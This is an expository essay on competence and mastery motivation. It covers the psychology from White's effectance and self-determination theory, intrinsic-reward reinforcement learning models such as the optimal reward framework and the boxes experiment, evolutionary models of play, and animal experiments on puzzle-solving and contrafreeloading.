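# Human mastery motivation as a test case for competence drives that outrun their function

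## What competence motivation is, and how to tell whether it exceeds its function

Competence motivation is the tendency to seek skill, improvement and effects on the world without a separate reward. People show it from infancy, and so do many other animals. *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits* (Deci and Ryan, 2000) describes a man who sits down at a keyboard in the evening, begins a piece of music and loses himself in it. Suppose he has done this for twenty years. He plays for nobody, earns nothing by it and will never take an examination, but he spends a whole winter on a passage that his left hand cannot manage. Natural selection presumably gave people an appetite for skill because it helped them feed themselves, avoid danger and raise children. His playing does not obviously help with any of these. The appetite may have exceeded its function, meaning the effect for which selection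 favoured it, or the practice may have a benefit that a casual observer misses.

Engineers sometimes reward a learning program for gaining skill or control, regardless of its eventual task, and want to know whether it will keep pursuing skill when the task no longer requires it. Psychologists have studied the human drive for competence for most of a century, under several names with slightly different meanings.

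### White's case against bodily drives

Clark Hull's 1943 theory of motivation, the leading one of that decade, included no separate need for competence. It derived motivation from four bodily needs: food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain. A need creates a drive, which is a state of arousal, and whatever behaviour reduces the arousal becomes a habit. Food is a primary reward in this theory because it is rewarding without any learning. A secondary reward, such as money, becomes rewarding because it predicts a primary one. Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci stress in *A History of Human Motivation Theories* that, for Hull, a secondary reward loses its power unless it is paired with the primary one again from time to time.

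Animal experiments repeatedly contradicted the rule. In 1930 Henry Nissen reported that rats would cross an electrified grid to reach an unfamiliar maze, even though exploring it raises arousal rather than lowering it. Harry Harlow's monkeys later worked at puzzles without any food reward. Hull's followers tried to explain these results in several ways. Some proposed that novelty makes an animal anxious and that exploring relieves the anxiety, but frightened animals explore less, and the obvious way to relieve fear of an object is to keep away from it. Others treated exploration as a secondary reward, since exploring animals sometimes find food. Ryan and his co-authors answer that young animals explore soon after birth, before they have had much chance to connect exploring with eating, and that the habit strongly resists extinction, the fading of a behaviour once its reward stops. Still others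 added new drives for exploration, manipulation and even avoiding boredom, but this emptied the word "drive" of its meaning, because boredom doesn't involve a shortage in any bodily tissue.

*Motivation reconsidered* (White, 1959) abandoned attempts to repair drive theory. Robert White, a Harvard psychologist, argued that alongside the bodily drives there is an inborn psychological tendency to have effects on one's surroundings. He called this tendency effectance, and the pleasure that goes with it a feeling of efficacy. It operates when no bodily need is urgent, so a creature that is fed and safe still investigates its surroundings. White wrote that such activity "satisfies an intrinsic need to deal with the environment". Robert Woodworth had written of the pleasure of being a cause in 1918, but behaviourism had since pushed the idea aside.

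Deterding, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2026), who went back to White's texts, point out that an effect can satisfy effectance without being intended or hard to achieve, as when a baby bats at a hanging spoon and hears it ring. Novelty does matter, though. Interest lasts while each action changes the situation and so suggests another, and White thought it subsides once exploration has used up the new possibilities. Psych Web's *Competence Motivation*, a textbook summary, attributes to him the seemingly opposite view that competence motives are never really satisfied in the way hunger is. The two views are compatible, because a person who loses interest in one rattle can still become interested in other rattles, then light switches, then violins. White gave effectance a stopping point within each situation but none over a lifetime, which leaves open whether the drive as a whole exceeds its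 function.

### Mastery motivation and the need for competence

White offered a concept without a way to measure it. In the 1970s the developmental psychologist Susan Harter divided effectance into parts that an experimenter could observe. She let children choose among puzzles of differing difficulty, rated how much pleasure their faces showed as they finished, and timed how long they stayed with an unsolvable puzzle. She also revised White's model to include failure, the influence of adults, and the way children gradually learn to reward themselves.

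A group at the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development came to study mastery motivation through infant testing. Leon Yarrow, who directed the laboratory, had found that apparent motivation in five-month-olds predicted their preschool IQ better than tests of infant development did. George Morgan, who worked with Yarrow, later helped develop the standard definition. *Assessing Mastery Motivation in Children Using the Dimensions of Mastery Questionnaire (DMQ)*, by Morgan, Józsa and Liao, describes mastery motivation as what moves a child to attempt a skill or task that is at least moderately challenging for that child. Its instrumental side is focused persistence, and its expressive side is chiefly pleasure during the work or just after success.

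The words "for that child" matter because a puzzle that absorbs one two-year-old is trivial for another, so time spent on a standard puzzle measures ability as well as motivation. Morgan's group therefore made sets of similar toys at several levels of difficulty, and tested each child at a level where the child could complete part of the task but could not finish it quickly. With this adjustment, children who develop atypically show no less mastery motivation than typically developing children of the same mental age, even though their parents rate it as low.

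A child's mastery motivation also varies from one activity to another. Calchei, Oo and Józsa (2023) surveyed 939 pupils for *Subject Specific Mastery Motivation in Moldovan Middle School Students*. Ninth-graders rated their motivation to master reading about as high as fifth-graders did, while the ratings for art fell steadily from grade to grade.

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed White's idea in another direction. Their self-determination theory names three basic psychological needs: competence, autonomy (the sense that one's actions are one's own) and relatedness. They define a need as a nutriment, something people do badly without, whether or not they say they value it. This is a claim about well-being rather than about how hard people will strive, and Deci and Ryan expect need and striving to diverge. An unusually strong desire to control a situation suggests to them that the person's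 needs were thwarted in the past, rather than that the person has a strong inborn need. If they are right, some of what looks like a drive exceeding its function is compensation for earlier deprivation.

### Four facets, and why they need separate evidence

Self-determination theory treats competence as one thing, but *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (Lintunen, Ady and colleagues, 2025) separates it into four, which members of the same group had identified in the theory's core texts from 1985 to 2023.

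| Facet | What the person notices | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Effectance | An action has a consequence, intended or not | A toddler flicks a light switch on and off |
| Skill use | There is an occasion for a skill, or the skill is in use | A retired joiner offers to hang a neighbour's door |
| Task performance | One does well at an intended task, perhaps to a standard that takes skill | Someone finishes a crossword without a mistake |
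| Capacity growth | One's skills have become stronger or more numerous | A beginner at juggling still drops every ball, but later than last week |

The classification has not settled. The 2026 article by Deterding and colleagues drops skill use and keeps the rest.

Video games can easily satisfy one facet of competence motivation without the others. Players enjoy lavish sound and light in response to a button press, whether or not they are playing well. They report high competence when a game assures them of success, even though they may not be improving. Players of very hard "Soulslike" games die repeatedly but say that what they learn keeps them playing.

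Deterding and colleagues wrote two of the facets as equations to show how much the choice between them matters. Let s(t) be success at attempt t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and C(t) the satisfaction from that attempt. If competence means task performance, then C(t) = s(t). If it means capacity growth, then C(t) = s(t) − s(t−1), the improvement since the previous attempt. Suppose the man at the keyboard always plays an old piece perfectly, and his success at a new one rises from 0.1 to 0.3 between two attempts. Under the performance equation, he gets a satisfaction of 1 from the old piece and 0.3 from the new one. Under the growth equation, he gets 0 from the old piece and 0.2 from the new one. Someone who maximises performance therefore never leaves the easiest task, while someone who maximises growth picks the hardest task that can still be learned and drops it as soon as they expect faster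 gains from another.

So the same behaviour can be evidence of excess on one reading but not on the other. A taste for performance predicts that someone will replay a mastered piece every night for years, which a taste for growth rules out. A taste for growth is consistent with taking up many hobbies and abandoning them.

The usual instruments do not help much here. Common questionnaires lean heavily towards task performance, with items such as "I was pretty skilled at this activity". Deterding and colleagues found only one item about growth, on learning interesting new skills, in the general-purpose scales they compared. Reports of satisfied competence are therefore weak evidence of whether people crave improvement. Observing behaviour has the same problem. Morgan and colleagues describe a small study of infants at 9, 12 and 24 months in which those who did more simple exploring in free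 play persisted less at challenging tasks. Using exploration to measure mastery motivation would have ranked those infants roughly backwards.

### Function, felt motive and the source of the reward

The phrase "for its own sake" describes what a person wants, which is often confused with the function of a trait. Deci and Ryan make the point about play, which is adaptive for children even though they do not play in order to feel competent. A child who builds a tower wants the tower. If selection favoured tower-builders, it did so because they grew up handier, though the child does not know this. Similarly, people do not eat peaches for the sake of reproductive success, but nobody concludes from this that hunger no longer serves its function.

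A lack of immediate use also doesn't show that the drive exceeds its function. Macmillan's *Beyond Classical and Operant Theories of Learning*, a textbook chapter, treats play and exploration as drives that natural selection produced because they promote learning, and notes that they occur most fully when an animal has no pressing need such as hunger or thirst. On that account, the drive should produce play with no immediate use when it is working properly.

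Pleasure in a skill can outlast every use the skill ever had if it is a primary reward, whereas a secondary reward should fade after its link to the primary one breaks. The early appearance of exploration suggests that competence is at least partly a primary reward, though a particular skill can also acquire secondary reward. If a teacher praised the man at the keyboard when he was nine, some of his present pleasure may be left over from that praise.

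Followers of B. F. Skinner gave a more sweeping reply, that "intrinsic motivation" is a name for behaviour whose reinforcement nobody has identified yet. This is a fair reply to any single observation, but as a general answer no observation could refute it, which is a good reason to define in advance what would count as excess.

### Four tests of excess and four rival explanations

The weakest test is whether competence-seeking persists without immediate benefit. Persistence is evidence against Hull's theory but against little else, because a drive that works through delayed benefits would also persist.

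A harder test is whether people stop seeking skill once they have enough, as they stop drinking once they have had enough water. The natural definition of enough skill is the level past which more skill brings no more food, safety, income or regard. Researchers rarely know where that level lies. By this test, the man at the keyboard exceeds the function of his motivation only if playing better would bring him no more of these benefits.

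Competence-seeking may also continue after a skill stops being useful, as when a telegraph operator keeps practicing Morse after the last office has closed. If he continues for thirty years, rather than just a month, that is strong evidence that the motivation exceeds its function.

The strictest test is whether the drive lowers fitness, that is, reproductive success, on balance across everyone who carries it and everything it leads them to do. One chess player who ruins his family for the game doesn't show that the drive is maladaptive, just as one man who chokes on a fishbone doesn't show that eating is. The result can also depend on the environment. A drive might have greatly raised fitness among foragers but lower it in a modern city, so whether it counts as excessive depends on whether the claim is about the past or the present.

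Four other explanations compete with excess for the same observations.

The **delayed benefit** account holds that practice now is useful later, as when a kitten's pouncing makes it a better hunter. It predicts that, other things being equal, those who play more will do better afterwards. The account fits the young, but it is strained when applied to a sixty-year-old practising at a keyboard.

One explanation is status, because skill impresses possible mates and allies even if the person practising never thinks of them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions a similar proposal for animals, that others prefer playful adolescents and young adults as mates. It also reports evidence that counts against a related idea, that play builds social bonds. Time spent playing as a juvenile is not associated with less aggression or more cohesion in any species that researchers have studied.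 If status explains mastery motivation, effort should drop when nobody could ever find out about the skill. Solitary practice alone does not refute this explanation, since people rehearse in private for what they show in public.

**By-product of a useful drive.** Perhaps no feasible mechanism could predict which skills will prove useful, so selection favored a general appetite for mastery that helps on average but sometimes leads people to practice useless skills. This explanation comes closest to conceding that the drive exceeds its function, because it accepts that the piano practice is useless and maintains only that the appetite behind it is useful. Showing that one skill is useless therefore doesn't count against the explanation, but evidence about how the whole drive affects fitness could.

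A person may still find a skill rewarding because of **a learned association that has not yet faded**, formed when the skill brought praise or money. If so, the attachment should weaken, though how long that should take is disputed. Exploration in very young animals counts against learned association as a general theory of competence motivation, but not as an explanation of one adult's attachment to one skill.

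Persistence without payoff is compatible with all of these explanations. When someone keeps practicing an obsolete skill, delayed benefit becomes a less plausible explanation, and after enough years so does learned association. Status remains quite plausible, since a useless accomplishment can impress people precisely because it is useless.

### A reward for competence and an agent that wants competence

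Most of the artificial cases come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called the agent, observes a situation and acts. A reward function, which the designer writes, then returns a number, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy, often over very many attempts, to increase the expected sum of rewards. The reward function corresponds to primary reward in animals, and the agent's learned predictions of future reward correspond to secondary reward.

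A competence reward is one that pays for achieving goals, for improving or for gaining control, whatever the final task. Lintunen and colleagues find existing examples for every facet. For effectance they choose a method called RIDE, from 2020, whose reward is

R = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √N(s′)

Here s and s′ are the situations before and after the action, φ is the agent's learned summary of a situation, and N is the number of times the agent has been in the new one. The numerator rewards the agent for changing its situation. The denominator reduces that reward as the new situation becomes familiar, so the reward for the same change is a tenth as large on the hundredth visit as on the first. This decline fairly represents White's remark that interest subsides.

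Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, asks whether a machine learning system can be said to be motivated to learn. The reward formula can't settle this, because it specifies only what the designer rewarded during training. The agent's intrinsic goal, what it pursues for its own sake after training, is a separate fact about the resulting policy. Quite different policies can earn the same high reward. One might seek skill as such, another might seek the final task and use skill as a means, and a third might be a bundle of habits that happened to earn reward. An observer may be unable to tell them apart while the agent stays in its training environment. To find out, the observer can switch off the reward, stop the training, and put the agent in a situation where practising conflicts with finishing the task. The difficulty is reversed for the man at the keyboard,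 who can say what he wants but has no record of what natural selection favoured.

The field's vocabulary makes it easy to confuse having goals with caring about competence. Lintunen and colleagues use "goal" to mean a parameter of the reward function that determines what the agent is currently meant to maximise, and "skill" to mean the policy for a given goal. An agent can have any number of goals in this sense without caring about competence.

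Behaviour can also be misleading evidence of a drive for competence. In CURIOUS, a system from 2019, an agent controls a robotic arm and chooses what to practise by learning progress, the recent change in its own success rate. It avoids skills it has mastered and those that are still too hard, and returns to skills it is forgetting. The designers wrote the rule that makes this choice, a short formula applied to a list of recent successes and failures. Training therefore did not have to produce a taste for progress, and the arm's behaviour is no evidence that it did, though it may resemble a child's appetite for improvement. The agent in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, from 2004, is a plainer case. It automatically adds a new skill to its repertoire whenever it encounters a striking event for the first time, such as a light coming on, and none of its reward is for having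 more skills.

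## Models of why selection would reward competence itself

Animals want food and sex directly, and if White was right they also want to have effects on their surroundings. Because natural selection acts on how many offspring an animal leaves, the simplest motive would be a wish for offspring, with food, safety and skill wanted only as means. Several groups have used computer models to work out when an animal does better if it likes the means than if it likes only the end. The explanation of excess as a by-product depends on the answer, because it assumes that a general appetite for mastery is beneficial on average.

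### A search for rewards, with a learner inside it

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg gave the problem a general form in 2010, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, which has the subtitle *An Evolutionary Perspective* and is not the 2004 paper of the same main title. Their optimal reward framework has an inner and an outer search. In the inner one, an agent spends a lifetime in a single environment and learns to collect as much reward as it can. The outer search stands in for evolution. It equips the same agent with one reward function after another, runs lifetimes in many environments with each, scores every lifetime for fitness, and keeps the reward function with the highest average score. In symbols:

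r_opt = argmax_{r ∈ R} E_{w ∼ P} E_{h ∼ ⟨A(r), w⟩} [F(h)]

A is the agent, and R is the set of reward functions it could have. An environment w is drawn from the distribution P, and h is the history of the agent's life in w when it learns from the reward function r. F(h) is the fitness of that history, and each E takes an average, first over the chance events of a life and then over environments. The formula gives the r with the highest average fitness.

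R always includes the fitness-based reward, which gives reward exactly when fitness rises, for instance one unit at each birth. The best reward in R therefore can't do worse than the fitness-based one. It can do better because births and meals are rare and come long after the actions that led to them, so a slow learner with one short life may never connect the two. The 2010 paper cites a similar conclusion from the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. The best goal for someone who fully understood how the world works would be to "maximize the expected number of your descendants", but anyone with less understanding does better to value eating and sex as well.

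The same reward function has to work in every environment, so it can only encode what the environments share, such as the fact that food comes in boxes. The agent has to learn the rest, such as where the boxes are.

### The boxes experiment

The agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid, which barriers with gaps in them divide into four rooms. Two boxes stand in two of the four corners. The six possible placements make six environments, and the boxes stay in place for the agent's lifetime. The agent can step in four directions, open a box or eat. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens a box, it stays half-open for one time step, and only then can the agent eat. One step later the box is fully open and the food, which the researchers imagine as prey, has escaped. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step, or after about ten steps on average. Each meal leaves the agent satiated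 for one step and adds one to its fitness.

The agent learns by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the reward to expect from each action in each situation. The researchers tried about 54,000 reward functions on it. Each function gave a number between −1 and 1 to every possible combination of hunger and box status, and ignored the agent's location. In one condition a lifetime lasted 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the other it lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000, a crude childhood in which nothing the agent did could raise its fitness. These are the winning reward functions, next to the best ones that depended on eating alone:

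| Agent's situation | Food throughout: best | Food throughout: fitness-based | Food in second half: best | Food in second half: fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
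| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Both of the best reward functions favour opening a box, separately from eating the food inside. When food is available throughout, a hungry agent gets 0.1 or 0.2 when a box opens and slightly less than zero the rest of the time. When food comes late, opening a box brings −0.01 instead of −0.05. This is still an incentive because adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the best behaviour, so only the 0.04 difference matters.

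The incentive helps most clearly when food comes late. In the foodless half of life, an agent with the fitness-based reward gets −0.01 at every step whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from. An agent with the best reward learns during this time how to reach the boxes and open them. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), an earlier account of the same experiment, reports that fitness under the best reward climbs at a nearly constant rate from step 10,000 onwards. Under the fitness-based reward, it rises slowly at first and then faster, because the agent still has to discover that opening boxes leads to food.

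The two agents also form different habits. The fitness-based agent mostly stays beside one box, waits for it to close, then opens it and eats. The other runs back and forth between the two boxes, which yields more food in most of the environments because the trip takes less time on average than a box takes to close.

Some of the 54,000 reward functions made the agent keep both boxes open even more of the time than the best one did, and those agents ate less because they didn't stop to take the food. Singh and colleagues found the same overshoot in a companion experiment with food and water. Drinking itself added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Every reward function that beat the fitness-based one penalised thirst, and fitness peaked at a penalty of about 0.04. Some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the agent drank when it should have been eating.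 In both experiments, rewarding a means to eating raised fitness only within a fairly narrow range of reward strengths.

The search found a narrow sort of competence reward in the boxes experiment. Nothing in the table rewards the agent for getting better at opening boxes, and only boxes count toward the reward. Of the four facets of competence, this is closest to effectance. The experiment is therefore more direct evidence for a built-in taste for manipulating things than for the built-in taste for improvement that the man at the keyboard seems to have.

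### Rewards that make up for a learner's limits

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested the idea that internal rewards help because the learner is limited. Their agent looks for a worm at the end of one of three dead-end corridors. When it eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor. The researchers let the agent plan a fixed number of steps ahead, from zero to nine, and searched for the best reward at each depth. Besides eating, the reward could include a bonus of 1 − 1/c for an action, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in that place. The bonus is 0 for an action it took one step ago and 0.9 for one it took ten steps ago, so it encourages the agent to keep moving around.

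An agent that could plan eight steps ahead could foresee a meal from anywhere on the grid, so no added reward worked better than rewarding it only for eating. An agent with no foresight acted at random whatever the reward. For agents that could plan only a few steps ahead, the bonus helped a great deal, in some cases as much as planning two steps further.

A second version hid the worm until the agent stood on it. The agent could plan any distance ahead, but it had no memory of where it had already looked, and its model of the world kept predicting food where it had found food before. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* reports that over lifetimes of 10,000 steps, an agent rewarded only for eating usually got stuck and ate about one worm, an agent moving at random ate about 61, and the agent with the best reward ate about 409. The best reward gave the bonus a weight of 0.989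 and eating a weight of only 0.147. Sorg and colleagues also built an agent that remembered which corridors it had searched. Over longer runs, the forgetful agent with the bonus ate at nearly two-thirds of that agent's rate, so the drive to look elsewhere partly made up for the missing memory.

The best drive can also steer an agent away from a challenge. In another of their environments, the shortest route ran through a dark room where the agent could not tell two positions apart, so it could not learn to predict the results of its moves. The best reward penalised places that the agent predicted badly, with a weight of −0.963, and added a small bonus for untried actions. The agent took a longer route and collected over six times as much food as one rewarded only for eating. Selection on such a learner would favour a dislike of what it can't master as well as an interest in what it can.

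If people are limited learners too, the results make a built-in reward for competence plausible. They also suggest, though nobody has tested this on people, that the reward is most useful to those who cannot yet see what a skill is for. A toddler banging a pan has no idea that handling objects will matter later, whereas an adult often knows which skills will be useful and could choose them for that reason. The same drive would therefore add less in adulthood, even if it stayed equally strong.

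### If the food never came

Singh and his co-authors did not run a lifetime in which the boxes stayed empty to the end, but from their reward table it is fairly safe to infer that the agent would keep opening them for as long as it lived. In the late-food condition, the agent already opened empty boxes for 10,000 steps. It observes its position, its hunger, the state of the boxes and any food on its square, but not the time, so it cannot tell step 30,000 from step 3,000. An agent that never opens a box gets −0.05 at every step, while one that opens a box every ten steps averages −0.046, so Q-learning would go on favouring the second pattern.

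In the late-food condition, where the first half of life has no food, a secondary reward for opening boxes would fade. Shaping rewards, which engineers add temporarily to speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best, would fade too, because their influence disappears as learning continues. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* contrasts shaping rewards with intrinsic rewards in the psychologists' sense, which last as long as an animal's reward for food does. A shaping reward would have helped in the late-food condition only if it had lasted through the whole foodless half.

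An agent that opened empty boxes for life would pass two of the tests of excess, because its behaviour would persist without benefit and continue after it had stopped being useful. Yet its reward function would be the best of the 54,000 across the lives used to select it. A drive can therefore persist uselessly in one unlucky life and still raise fitness on average. Opening empty boxes would not lower fitness even in that life, because there would be nothing to eat. It would lower fitness if food turned up outside the boxes, but probably only slightly, because the incentive to open a box is about a tenth of the incentive to eat.

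This inference is limited because the agent would never stop partly as a result of the researchers searching only among reward functions that could not make it stop. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) removed that restriction. It used a neural network as the reward function, gave it the agent's whole life history as input, and adjusted it over many simulated lifetimes to maximise the total task reward in each. In one environment, the agent had 200 attempts to reach an invisible goal, whose location was fixed within a lifetime but changed between lifetimes. The learned reward function rewarded the agent for visiting new places until it found the goal, and then for going straight back to it. Two standard curiosity bonuses, which the researchers had not fitted to this environment, kept rewarding exploration after the agent had found the goal, and this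 hindered the agent.

In another environment, two objects swapped values every 250 attempts. The learned reward began to discourage the agent's settled habit a few attempts before each swap, so the agent adapted faster. The network did worse when Zheng and colleagues gave it only the present moment as input.

So selection can produce a drive that stops at the right point, provided that the reward can depend on the past and that stopping is beneficial in the environments. If White was right, the human appetite for competence stops in this way within each situation but not over a lifetime. Perhaps learning another skill was nearly always useful in the environments where the appetite evolved, or perhaps no variant that stopped ever arose. The simulations cannot distinguish these possibilities.

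### Play as inferior but safe practice

A learner that gets no food from its boxes in childhood loses nothing by opening them. Real young animals use energy when they play and sometimes put themselves in danger, and they could practise on the real task instead. In *The practicality of practice*, Mallpress and Špinka (2023) asked whether play can still be worthwhile despite these drawbacks. They modelled a young mammal whose energy reserves and ability can vary. Between first moving about on its own and reaching sexual maturity, it chooses 200 times whether to spend its spare time foraging, playing or resting. A parent also feeds it occasionally during the first 50 steps. It starves if its reserves reach zero, and it needs reserves of at least 150 units at the end to breed.

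The researchers deliberately made play unattractive. Foraging uses 2 units of energy and brings in 5 with a probability of 0.7, whereas play uses 3 and brings in nothing. Foraging is also more likely to raise ability by one point, with a probability of 0.8 against 0.5 for play. Play's only advantage is safety. In the version where the skill is escaping predators, a beginner has a 0.005 probability of dying at each step of foraging, which falls as ability grows. For play, the probability is 0.0002 at every level of ability.

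The method is stochastic dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step. At the end, each combination of reserves and ability has a known value. One step earlier, the value of a choice is the average value of the states it might lead to, and the best choice is the one with the highest value. Repeating this back to the start gives the best choice for every possible state at every age. After weaning, for example, the value of playing with reserves x and ability a at time t amounts to

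U_play(x, a, t) = (1 − m) × [s × U(x − c, a + 1, t + 1) + (1 − s) × U(x − c, a, t + 1)]

where m is the risk of dying while playing, s the chance of learning something, c the energy cost, and U the value of the resulting state if the animal chooses well from then on.

In the predator version, the animals spent all their spare time playing until weaning, and less and less after it. This is because, under the model's parameters, predators would kill about 18 per cent of beginners that foraged through those 50 steps, even allowing for what they learned on the way, but about 1 per cent of those that played. The animals still spent at least a twentieth of their spare time playing when play used 5 units, two and a half times as much as foraging. For play to persist, though, foraging had to be at least six times as risky for a beginner as play.

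In another version of the model, where play trained hunting, about 40 per cent of the animals were playing at any moment early in life and none were after weaning. Even this much play occurred only if beginners failed at least nine hunts in ten. When play was the only way to train for courtship and fighting, it continued up to maturity and was worthwhile almost regardless of its drawbacks. Mallpress and Špinka find this result less compelling because the animal has no other way to train. When foraging trained those social skills better than play did, play still took up much of the middle of youth. In that version, most animals reached full ability by about step 140, and from about step 150 they only rested.

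That last result makes the test of sufficient skill more definite. In the model, practice stops being worthwhile when ability reaches its ceiling or too little time remains to use it. However, the model calculates the best schedule of play without including any drive that would make an animal follow it. A real kitten cannot work out the schedule by dynamic programming, so it presumably needs something like the boxes agent's built-in reward, which might match the best schedule well or badly. The schedule also ends at sexual maturity, so it cannot show that practice is still worthwhile for a pianist of sixty.

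The researchers acknowledge that they assumed play is beneficial and asked only when its benefit outweighs its costs. They expect the model to predict the direction of changes but not their size. The equations don't distinguish play from deliberate drill. The researchers quote the zoologist Caroline Loizos, who objected that "there is no reason why the animal should not just practise". They tentatively reply that because prey and terrain are unpredictable, varied and exaggerated movements may prepare an animal better than repetition does. Such movements may also train several abilities at once and help the animal discover new ways of doing things.

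In a 2015 simulation by Auerbach, Kanarek and Burghardt, play that brought no benefit established itself in a small part of a population. The players used up food that non-players would otherwise have eaten, which harmed the non-players. If this can happen in nature, the existence of play does not prove that it works as practice, and only field data on whether players later do better can settle the question for a given species.

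### Well suited to which environment?

The models show that a built-in reward for competence can be adaptive, even when it has some disadvantage and brings no benefit for half a lifetime, but they cannot show that the human one has the right strength today. In each case the researchers chose the environments and the list of candidate rewards or activities, and a computer then found the best candidate by thorough search. Natural selection could act only on the variants that arose, and it did so in environments that were not modern.

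A reward that is ideal for its environment may still leave the agent discontented. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, applied the optimal reward framework to two human habits, getting used to what one has and comparing it with what one would like. They defined an agent's reward as a weighted sum of three terms: the payoff r from the task, r minus the payoff the agent had come to expect, and r minus a fixed level of aspiration ρ. Suppose the payoff is always 1 and ρ is 2. The middle term falls to zero once the agent expects 1, and the last term stays at −1.

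Agents with such rewards learned faster than agents rewarded for the task alone. They also earned considerably more in a wide range of environments, especially where payoffs were rare or kept changing. They were less happy, but only in the sense that they received less of this adjusted reward. Setting the aspiration level too high also hurt their performance. The tasks did not involve skill, but the middle term resembles the capacity-growth equation, in which only improvement is satisfying. A musician who no longer enjoys last year's pieces may therefore have the kind of reward that selection would favour, but may still be aiming too high for their own good.

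A change of environment can do more damage. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for the best mixture of simple drives, such as rewards for seeing something new, picking up an object or opening a door. The selected mixture helped agents learn the tasks used in the search and a harder task outside it. Metoyer then retrained agents with the same drives after adding an action that satisfied all of them without the agent having to see, carry or open anything. Most of those agents failed to learn a task that every agent had solved without the extra action, and on average they did worse than agents with no built-in drives. The search did not select against this shortcut because it was absent from the environments used. The video games that assure players of success are a rough human counterpart, and nothing like them existed when selection shaped the human taste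 for competence.

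## Laboratory experiments on working without a payoff

The agent in the boxes experiment opened empty boxes because Singh and his co-authors had given it a reward for doing so. To test whether animals and children have a similar reward, experimenters either give them a task that brings no food or let them choose between working for something and getting it free. These experiments bear mainly on the weakest of the four tests of excess, whether competence-seeking persists without immediate benefit. None of them measures how many offspring the subjects have, and most last between a few minutes and a few weeks, which is too short to detect a benefit that arrives a year later.

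### Monkeys and mechanical puzzles

Harlow, Harlow and Meyer (1950), in *Learning Motivated by a Manipulation Drive*, tested eight rhesus monkeys with a mechanical puzzle. To open it, a monkey had to pull out a pin, undo a hook and lift a hinged cover, and there was nothing underneath. Within about two weeks, monkeys were opening the puzzle quickly without having been given food for it. In a longer test Harlow described the same year, two monkeys kept taking a more complicated puzzle apart for ten hours and still had not lost interest.

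When the researchers added food, the monkeys made more mistakes than before, although Hull's theory predicts that they should have improved. *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation* (Di Domenico and Ryan, 2017) adds that monkeys given food rewards became less likely to handle the puzzles spontaneously than monkeys given none, an effect that Deci later found in people. A monkey that expects a raisin under the cover might tug at the cover before dealing with the pin, which may explain the mistakes. This explains the drop in spontaneous handling less well, though an animal that has come to expect food may lose interest when there is none.

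The monkeys learned to open the puzzle before it had ever given them food, so they could not have learned from the puzzle itself to associate it with food. Status is an unlikely motive for a caged monkey undoing a hook. Boredom is more plausible, because a cage offers very little to do, and a monkey that works at a puzzle for ten hours there might ignore the same puzzle in a forest. The experiment also ended too soon to show whether monkeys that had practised on fastenings were handier later.

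Later experiments with monkeys had conflicting results. Watson, Shively and Voytko (1999), in *Can puzzle feeders be used as cognitive screening instruments?*, gave female monkeys a feeder with several levels of difficulty. Occasionally a monkey threw away the pellet it had just won to start on the next level. Edwards, Rottman and colleagues (2014), in *Do Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella) Diagnose Causal Relations*, gave capuchins a machine that lit up and made a sound when certain objects touched it. The monkeys readily tried objects on the machine and worked out which ones activated it when food came out too, but they did not test new objects when it produced only lights and sounds. White's effectance should make lights and sounds attractive in themselves, so either the capuchins have less of it than Harlow's monkeys did or this machine was a poor way to arouse it.

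### Earned food and free food

A monkey that plays with a puzzle when there is no food around gives up nothing, so an animal's choice to work is more revealing when free food is within reach. In 1963 Glen Jensen trained about 200 rats to press a bar for food pellets, then put a dish of the same pellets in the cage. Most of the rats kept pressing for some of their food, and those that had made more rewarded presses beforehand earned a larger share of it. Psychologists call working for food when the same food is free contrafreeloading. By a common definition, an animal prefers to work only if it earns at least half of what it eats. *Contrafreeloading Indicating the Behavioural Need to Forage* lists reports of the behaviour in mice, pigs, giraffes, grizzly bears, starlings and Siamese fighting fish, among many other species.

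Even in rats the preference is unreliable. Hothersall, Huey and Thatcher (1973), in *The preference of rats for free or response-produced food*, found that most rats chose the free food. Jensen's finding about training also suggests an explanation that does not require a taste for work. A rat that has pressed a bar a thousand times has usually just eaten a pellet when it presses again, so the pellet may have become a signal to press. Consistent with this, trained animals shifted towards free food when experimenters changed the food's flavour between training and test.

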